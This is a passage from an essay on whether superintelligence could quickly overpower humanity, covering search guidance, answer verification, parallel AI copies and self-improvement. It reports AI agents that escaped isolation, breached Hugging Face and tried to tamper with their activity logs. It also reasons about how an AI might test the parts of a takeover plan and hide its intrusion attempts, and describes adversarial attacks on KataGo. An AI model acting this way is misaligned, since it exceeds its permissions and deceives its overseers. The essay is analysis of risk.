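This could be a coincidence, as Jones says, and it comes from one simple game. But it suggests that even a well-guided search gets about the same improvement from each doubling of computation. Such steady improvements can still decide a contest. On Jones's figures, a player with ten times its opponent's computation would have a lead of 500 Elo points and win about 95 per cent of games, at least until both played perfectly.

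### Guidance in recent systems

The space of possible answers for a language model is far larger than the spaces of board games. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{2000}$ possible versions. A model picks each token using patterns learned from human writing, so it follows one plausible path through the space instead of listing every version.

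On long tasks, a modest improvement in judgement can help more than any plausible increase in speed. Suppose a task takes 2,000 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish about once in 500 million attempts ($0.99^{2000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$). A model that gets 99.9 per cent right will finish about once in seven ($0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14$). The first model would have to run about 70 million times faster to finish as often as the second. The difference is smaller for real systems, which can notice and correct many of their mistakes.

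Developers have worked hard to improve this kind of judgement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model by rewarding correct final answers. With one attempt per problem, the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaZero's but gave it up, partly because the space of possible texts is much larger than that of chess, and partly because it could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well. The model instead learned to try an approach, notice problems and start again within a single line of reasoning.

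Learned guidance also works on proteins. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model*, trained a model called ESM3 on billions of natural proteins and used it to design a new fluorescent one. They started it with a few essential residues and part of a known structure. After two rounds of laboratory tests on fewer than 200 designs, they found one that glowed about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58 per cent of its 229 residues matched its closest known relative. Specifying one sequence of that length takes about 990 bits of information. Testing 200 random sequences would have supplied fewer than 8 of those bits, so nearly all the guidance came from the starting information and from what the model had learned about proteins that had already evolved.

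### People and apes

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues against a pessimistic view that he calls the "intelligence fizzle", mainly using evidence from human evolution. On this view, most solution spaces are exponentially large, so each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computation, and a million geniuses achieve only a little more than one does.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and human nerve cells are not noticeably faster. Yet people have built nuclear reactors and travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference comes from better ways of thinking. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so evolution would have got from apes to humans much sooner if size alone were enough.

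Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. When more efficient ways of thinking evolved, our ancestors could have kept the same abilities with smaller brains and saved energy. Their brains grew instead, so a larger brain must have become more worthwhile as its methods improved. This suggests that returns to intelligence were not falling sharply at the time. It doesn't show how large those returns were or whether they continue above the human level, and Yudkowsky admits that the evidence is hard to turn into numbers.

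The main reply is that culture explains most of what humans have achieved. A person raised without language or teaching could not build a reactor either. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns is passed on. Experiments with young children also support the reply. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning from others. So a human advantage in general problem-solving may start small and grow as children learn what earlier generations found out.

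If culture explains most of the difference, humans may have made a one-time jump when they became able to build up knowledge over generations. Greater intelligence would then not give a machine a second jump of that size. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously but thinks people are far from the limits of communication. They pass ideas on slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy skills directly. He also doubts that chimpanzees would ever learn linear algebra, even if skills could be copied directly between their brains.

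The two explanations are hard to separate, because culture needed brains that could use it. Either way, the comparison supports the claim that guidance matters more than speed. Culture is a form of guidance, since each generation learns from it which of the countless possible tools, foods and methods are worth trying. The comparison is weaker evidence that a machine somewhat smarter than people would gain a similar advantage over them. Language models have already learned from much of written human culture, so they start with this guidance and would need another source of guidance to gain as large an advantage.

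### Are the problems too hard for anyone?

Some critics argue that mathematics limits what any intelligence can do. Many important problems are *NP-hard*, which roughly means that a method that solved one of them quickly in every case would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With known methods, the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so no realistic speed-up would help much.

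The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that this limit probably applies to everything in the physical world. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), he examines a popular claim that soap films can solve an NP-hard problem by settling into the shortest network that joins a set of pegs. He dipped two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water and found that, with more than a few pegs, the film often settled into a longer network. He suggests adopting the working principle that no physical method can solve such problems efficiently, much as physicists assume that signals cannot travel faster than light. If he is right, a superintelligence could not solve every problem it could state.

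But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and typical cases are often much easier. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, is NP-hard. Yet Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities*, proved that they had the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. They could do this because real maps have a lot of structure that lets a program rule out most routes without examining them.

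A good enough answer is often easier to find than the best one. The computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. That difference wouldn't matter to someone making deliveries. Similarly, a plan only has to work, even if a slightly better one exists.

Accepting an imperfect solution does not always make a problem easier, however. One standard problem has a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three simple statements is true. Choosing true or false at random for every statement satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that reliably doing any better is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied.

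Proteins have been central to this dispute. Yudkowsky argued that AI would learn to predict how proteins fold because evolution had repeatedly found ones that fold reliably. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a forum post, objects that folding is NP-hard in standard mathematical models. It argues that living things use only a small, highly regular subset of possible proteins, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, succeeded because it learned from a great deal of data about that subset. The post concludes that any such program is bound to fail on proteins outside the subset.

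The post is right that AlphaFold's success doesn't make the general problem easy, but its last claim is too strong. In *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues (2003) designed a 93-residue protein with a shape that nobody had seen in nature, and the real molecule closely matched the design. A designer also has an advantage over someone who must predict the shape of whatever protein turns up, because she can choose proteins whose shapes are easy to predict. A planner can likewise choose plans whose outcomes are easy to predict.

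### Problems that are hard by design

Encryption is different because its designers try to remove all guidance. A common form uses 128-bit keys. A key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with 60 wrong bits, so someone guessing keys never learns whether she is getting closer. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try them all. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

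Better thinking may help even here, since nobody has proved that the usual ciphers are secure against every method. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of an American government competition for new standards. They used a theorem from 1997 whose connection to the scheme its designers had missed. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. No plausible amount of extra hardware could have found the key by trying every possibility. Still, many experts have studied the most widely used ciphers for decades without finding a comparable weakness. Attackers usually get around encryption by stealing passwords or exploiting faulty software.

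### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general limit in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Averaged over all possible problems, every search method that never tests the same candidate twice does equally well, so a clever method does no better than random guessing.

For example, suppose there are three candidates and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible combinations of results. Whichever two candidates a searcher tests, at least one works in six of the eight combinations, so she succeeds in three quarters of cases. The first result doesn't help her choose the second candidate, because all combinations count equally and candidates that work don't tend to be near each other.

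Real-world problems have regularities that a searcher can exploit. A small change to a car or a protein usually has a limited effect, and the same physical laws apply everywhere. Some critics take the theorem to show that general intelligence is impossible, which would be true if problems were drawn at random from the set of all possible ones. In nearly all of those, how well one candidate works is no guide to how well similar candidates work. Yudkowsky's 2008 post mentions the theorem as showing that thought would be useless in a completely disordered universe.

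In practice, the theorem means that guidance has to come from some knowledge of the problem. Hibbard (2008) proved a related result for a simplified version of a well-known mathematical measure of intelligence. The result shows that a system's score depends on which environments the measure counts and how heavily it weights them. A system can therefore be excellent at the problems it trained on and poor at others that look similar.

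### Blind spots in Go

Go provides the clearest example of such a weakness. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and KataGo, one of the strongest, is available for anyone to study. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and eventually won more than 97 per cent of games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

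Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it had learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Deeper search helped, but the attacker still won most of its games when KataGo considered up to ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

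KataGo's developers began training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence, along with training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers and replacing its network with one of a different design. Both forms of training helped against the old attacks. But newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the developers' version, 81 per cent against the repeatedly trained one and 78 per cent against the one with the new design.

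These results are good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. A system carrying out a long plan in the real world would meet many unfamiliar situations, and it might fail badly in some of them. People might even be able to find its weaknesses in advance, but the attackers needed huge numbers of practice games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from them. Defenders could prepare this way only if they had a copy of the dangerous system and could test it safely.

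The experiments also give some support to the view that a much faster AI could find dangerous plans. A fairly weak program, searching with a clear goal and plenty of practice, found a reliable way to beat KataGo, a much stronger player. People had missed this method in years of using KataGo. Human institutions and computer networks probably also have weaknesses that people have missed, and an AI that could simulate them accurately might find these in the same way.

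### Open-ended problems

Board games have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, all of which most decisions in life lack. Heylighen argues that this difference makes fears of an all-powerful superintelligence exaggerated. He writes that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but that additional reasoning about societies, markets and ecosystems soon brings diminishing returns, because they involve incomplete information, chance and constant surprises.

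Heylighen supports this with an argument about combinations. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around $4 \times 10^{88}$ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to its plans would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and every living person. It would also have to consider how its countermeasures affected one another, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust. He concludes that no intelligence could ever finish this task.

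That is true of removing every obstacle, but a plan can succeed without doing so. Builders put up bridges without listing everything that might go wrong. They deal with the likely dangers, leave a margin of safety and repair what breaks. Chess programs play far better than people without examining every possible game, and Heylighen explains that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by considering only plausible next steps. His argument rules out a machine that plans by checking every possibility, but few defenders of the extinction argument have such a machine in mind.

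Heylighen's point about diminishing returns is stronger. AlphaZero could generate its own guidance because the rules of chess determine who won each game. Nobody can practice on a million banking crises and see the true result of each attempt. Heylighen notes that language models got most of their guidance from the written record of what people had learned by dealing with the world, and he thinks the models have now absorbed most of that record. Further knowledge would have to come from new observations, which take time and equipment.

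He also cites early evidence from a test of AI agents on research. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, especially as the systems are improving quickly, but they fit the idea that current AI is better at carrying out well-defined work than at judging what is worth doing and whether it has succeeded.

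Any plan to overpower humanity would combine fairly well-structured problems, such as finding flaws in software or designing a molecule with a given shape, with the poorly structured problem of predicting how governments, armies and frightened people will react. A capable planner would presumably prefer plans that depend as little as possible on such predictions. A general with a far larger army, for example, doesn't need to guess every enemy move.

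## What many copies add, and why answers must be checked

Training a leading AI model takes months, but copying one takes only as long as copying a large file. Once a developer has built one capable AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips will support, each working on a different idea. Together, the copies can try more possible solutions in the same time, even if none of them thinks faster than a person. On hard problems, they also produce far more wrong answers than right ones, so the answers must be checked to find the right ones.

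### How large an AI workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. Dividing by 500,000 tokens, their figure for a researcher's working day, gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^5} = 2 \times 10^7$$

or 20 million researchers. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. Their tenfold allowance for error in the 500,000 gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

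The calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which nobody knows. If it cost 100 times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company employs. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

The 20 million figure already includes the machines' speed, because it measures how many days of human work they could do in one day. A copy that writes 54 tokens a second nonstop does about nine researcher-days of work every 24 hours, and about 2.1 million such copies would use up the $10^{13}$ tokens in a day. The company could run fewer copies at a higher speed, but it can't have 20 million researchers who each also think many times faster than a person.

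Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Whether a larger number of copies can make up for lower ability depends on the problem. The simplest case to study is one in which every copy makes its own attempt.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

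$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99 per cent chance. Twenty million copies making one attempt each would have the same 63 per cent chance on a problem where only one attempt in 20 million works.

Optimisation power grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, just as it does with the logarithm of speed. Twenty million random guesses are worth about 24 bits, enough to extend an exhaustive search through protein sequences by five or six residues. Copies achieve much more when each is a skilled guesser, because the chance of success $p$ is then not tiny to start with.

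*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts improved language models' results. In one test, models had to repair real faults in published software. An open model by DeepSeek fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt passed the software's own tests for 56 per cent of the faults. The best system making a single attempt at the time fixed 43 per cent. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework, for less than a third of the price.

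The formula is too optimistic when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 0.002 chance of solving any problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the others. Its average chance is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts at each problem will solve only 43 per cent of the set, and no number of attempts will solve more than half. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of older models, on a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of them in 10,000 attempts at each.

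### When the verifier makes mistakes

A *verifier* is whatever checks a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human judge. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A million attempts would produce ten times as many accepted answers, of which 9 per cent would still be right. If $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

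$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts, $k$, does not appear in this formula. Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but it doesn't make the right answer easier to find.

| Right answers among attempts | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 0.01% | Accepts one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 9% right | 91% right | 99.9% right |
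| One in a million | 0.01% right | 1% right | 50% right |

The rarer the right answers are, the better the verifier has to be. This matters for the argument about superintelligence because the reason for running millions of copies is to find extremely rare answers.

Rejecting right answers is less serious than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier also rejected half of the right answers, twice as many attempts could make up for the loss, although the share of accepted answers that are right would fall to about 5 per cent.

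Brown and colleagues found a large gap between producing a right answer and recognising it. They gave a small Llama model 100 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, and at least one attempt was right for 82.9 per cent of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, the figure rose to 98.4 per cent. To choose one answer per problem without an answer key, the researchers tried taking the most common answer and using a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5 per cent right to only 41.4. Voting fails on hard problems because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is never the most common one.

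Software tests verify answers better than votes do, but they miss some mistakes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a standard set of programming exercises, each with a few tests. They took programs that passed these tests and ran many more tests on them. One faulty program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It had passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

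Weaker models wrote more of these wrong programs that passed the short tests. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of repetition would have let those models catch up on these exercises. The result also casts some doubt on the 56 per cent that Brown and colleagues reported, because the same tests selected and graded the repairs, and a bad repair that passed would have gone unnoticed.

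Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a search should stop. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and an accepted answer to one of the hard problems that remain is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, none of the four models they plotted should have made more than five attempts, even if computation were free. If wrong answers do enough harm, a weak model should make no attempts at all.

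These experiments used models from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the problem with tests remains. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues in March 2026, found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected many AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

A second check can help a great deal. Two independent verifiers that each accept 1 per cent of wrong answers will together accept only 0.01 per cent, which raises the share of right answers in the first example from 9 to 91 per cent. But copies of one model that check each other's work are unlikely to be independent, because they tend to overlook the same things, just as every copy of KataGo would have missed the same trap.

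### Duplicated work and steps in order

Copies that think alike also tend to try the same things. Trammell (2026) begins by contrasting goods with ideas in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Twice as many bakers can always bake twice as much bread, but twice as many researchers may write the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

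Researchers who choose ideas at random still duplicate much of their work. If 1,000 researchers each independently pick one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, they will examine about 632 different ideas, but only one if they all have the same favourite. Trammell thinks this lack of variety severely limits present AI systems, because copies of a model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, since they can change an artificial mind much more freely than a human one and could make a team of AI systems more varied than any human team.

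Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably go through the whole process several times. If a share $s$ of a job consists of such steps and $N$ workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish

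$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

times as fast as one worker would. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With $s = 0.05$, a team of 100 is 17 times as fast as one worker, and a team of 20 million is 20 times as fast. Nearly all of those 20 million researchers add nothing.

Faster thinking shortens the steps that must be done in order, which adding copies cannot do. If each copy in that team also thinks 43 times as fast as a person, those steps speed up by the same factor, and the team finishes 860 times as fast as one human worker. This holds only if no step has to wait for a machine to run or a lab culture to grow.

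Researchers can increase the number of copies that work together usefully. Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining work *parallelization technology*, and gives the example of a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. He expects a large one-time gain when AI systems replace human researchers, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and read each other's records without years of training.

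Trammell then distinguishes three outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, it will not hold progress back. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though later than simple models predict. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured which outcome applies. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

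### Where generating and checking has worked

Searches of this kind have already found things that people had missed. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and another program scores the results. The highest-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round, so the scores guide the search as well as check its results.

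AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this case, which dated from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic way to score candidates.

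Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, and it very rarely accepts a false proof if somebody has translated the problem into Lean correctly. In September 2026 Epoch AI used Lean to set a test of 68 problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

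Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five leading models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but its whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, because it used up its budget on the other 66 problems.

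Companies' own figures can obscure this difference. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find ten results it published in August would cost roughly $2,000. That may well be true of the successful attempts, but it doesn't give the cost of the failed ones.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and various set-ups. It solved three more problems, bringing the total to five, at a cumulative cost of over $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three in between a third and a half of attempts. It failed all 172 attempts on the remaining problems. If each of those attempts had had a 2 per cent chance of success, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of them all failing. Astra's chance of solving most of these problems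 was therefore probably very small, and a few more attempts would not have helped.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, have a model of research that fits this pattern. As futureecon's *Does AI speed up research?* describes it, an AI agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. Sending the robot back to the same tree yields little more fruit, but a taller robot would reach new branches.

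A more capable AI seems to have arrived within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and OpenAI published many of those solutions in a single release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October. It contained 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about eleven problems for every family of results, though a family doesn't always correspond to one problem. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service.

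Checking has gone more slowly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. The company revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

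There is still little independent confirmation of the results. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Anyone can run the Lean proofs, and Epoch AI links to those that settle problems in its set. Specialists have to check the other results by reading the manuscripts, and there are far more manuscripts than specialists with time to read them. On present evidence, the release shows that a machine can solve many open problems, but the exact number is uncertain.

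Machines may take over much of the checking too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's timings for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 more to translate it into formal language and verify it. Translation can be harder than this. Epoch AI reports that an 18-page proof of an earlier OpenAI result ran to 1.2 million lines in the formal language Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated.

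Even a perfect proof checker cannot establish whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of a solution. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving, a judgement Erdős and Bloom had made before the AI systems started work on the problems.

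### Research without a proof checker

In most research, no program can score the answers. That may help explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but not the research. Engineering can be checked quickly, since a program either runs or crashes, but only the scientists who had posed the questions could judge the finished studies.

Running the same agents a thousand times would have produced a thousand studies for the same few scientists to read. If one in a thousand were good and the scientists mistook 1 per cent of the bad ones for good, only about 9 per cent of the studies they accepted would be good, as in the earlier example. An agent that could judge its own work as well as the scientists did would spare them that reading, but it would probably also have produced better studies.

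The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced a machine-learning paper, from the first idea to the final text. The paper passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. They also cite tests in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. If that ability extends beyond a few settings, human judgement will no longer limit how many candidate ideas a large workforce can sort through.

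Answers are fairly easy to check in AI research, because an agent can often change a program, run it and measure whether it improved. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback from the world may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

### Which parts of a hostile plan are easy to check?

Computer intrusion is among the easiest parts of a plan to check, because someone who has a copy of a program can attack the copy, see at once whether the attack works, and try again as often as she likes without anyone noticing. Running many copies of an AI system is therefore especially useful for finding software flaws.

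In July 2026, AI agents combined this advantage with teamwork that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents could share their work without human help, so duplicated effort may limit AI systems less than their similar thinking would suggest, at least when each success is easy to recognise.

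The design of a harmful substance is harder to check. A computer can predict how a molecule will behave and rule out most bad candidates, but its predictions can be wrong, and the reliable test is a laboratory experiment.

Predictions about how people will react are even harder to check. A system could get some feedback on small deceptions by sending different messages to thousands of people and seeing which ones persuade, but it could not repeatedly test how a national government would react in an emergency.

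A plan to cause human extinction can't be tested in full before it is carried out, so a planner would have to rely on a simulation of how people and institutions would respond. Some plans that succeed in the simulation would fail in reality. Searching through more plans makes this problem worse, because the plan with the best score is often one that the simulation overrates. Weak models found programs that passed poor tests for the same reason.

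The parts also have to work together. If a plan has ten parts and each has a 91 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 39 per cent chance, assuming that the parts are independent and the planner can't replace any that fail. At 99 per cent each, the whole plan has a 90 per cent chance. Good verifiers for most of the parts would therefore help a planner a great deal, but the whole plan would still be no more likely to work than the one part that nobody can test.

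How certain a planner needs to be depends on how much it would lose by failing. With a 9 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth making only if the loss from failure would be less than a tenth of the gain from success. An AI system whose attack failed would probably lose its hardware and its freedom to act, which is a strong reason to wait for better odds. But many failures do the attacker almost no harm. Companies block attempted intrusions every day without finding out who was behind them, and a system could hide its early attempts among these.

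A system with millions of copies could also pursue several plans at once. If ten plans each had an independent 9 per cent chance of success, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The plans probably would not be independent, though, because copies of the same planner would make the same mistaken assumptions about people, and the first plan discovered would put people on guard against the others.

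## Whether AI can keep improving AI, and whether compute stops it

A developer with millions of automated researchers would presumably assign many of them to AI research. If they found a way to run more copies on the same chips, or to train a more capable successor, the next round of research would have a larger or better workforce. Good's intelligence explosion is this loop repeated many times. But each round may use up the easiest improvements, so the loop could speed up, hold a steady pace or slow to a stop.

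### Returns on reinvested thinking

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reactor to introduce the question of whether AI can keep improving AI. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in which splitting atoms released neutrons that could split more atoms. The pile's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced in the next generation. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

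For an AI system, the counterpart of *k* is the return on cognitive reinvestment. If the return is below 1, improvements soon taper off, which is the "fizzle" that Yudkowsky argues against. If it is slightly above 1, AI systems join the economy as a growing supply of workers, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If the return is well above 1, a single system can improve itself quickly by rewriting its software and taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

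Yudkowsky expects high returns from AI improving itself, partly because people have never been able to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made later discoveries easier, but nobody could use them to get faster neurons or a larger cortex. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself. That is a real difference, but it also makes human history a poor guide to how large the returns would be.

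Bostrom's book puts the same idea in a formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Recalcitrance* is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that design effort rises in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as ability, the two cancel out and ability grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, ability grows faster than exponentially. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near the human level, partly because a program could quickly read what people have written and spread to more hardware. Nobody has a direct way to measure recalcitrance, so this reasoning alone can't settle how fast ability would grow.

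Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether AI can keep improving AI. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which spends millions on tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson also doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a small team would still have lacked the many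 small insights that good tools need.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to it, and a better computer mouse does not give its inventor a better brain. He and Hanson also disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. Hanson pointed out that ideas leak between competitors, which had kept the early leaders in farming and industry from getting as far ahead as the first living things did.

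In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on a more successful example than Engelbart. Intel has used its own chips to design faster ones for decades, yet its growth has slowed. Vinding adds that hardware production and energy would soon limit progress even if a million times as many agents worked on software. The Engelbart and Intel examples are good evidence that better tools need not cause runaway growth while people still do much of the thinking, but weaker evidence about a loop in which the tools do all the thinking.

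### Thorstad's objections

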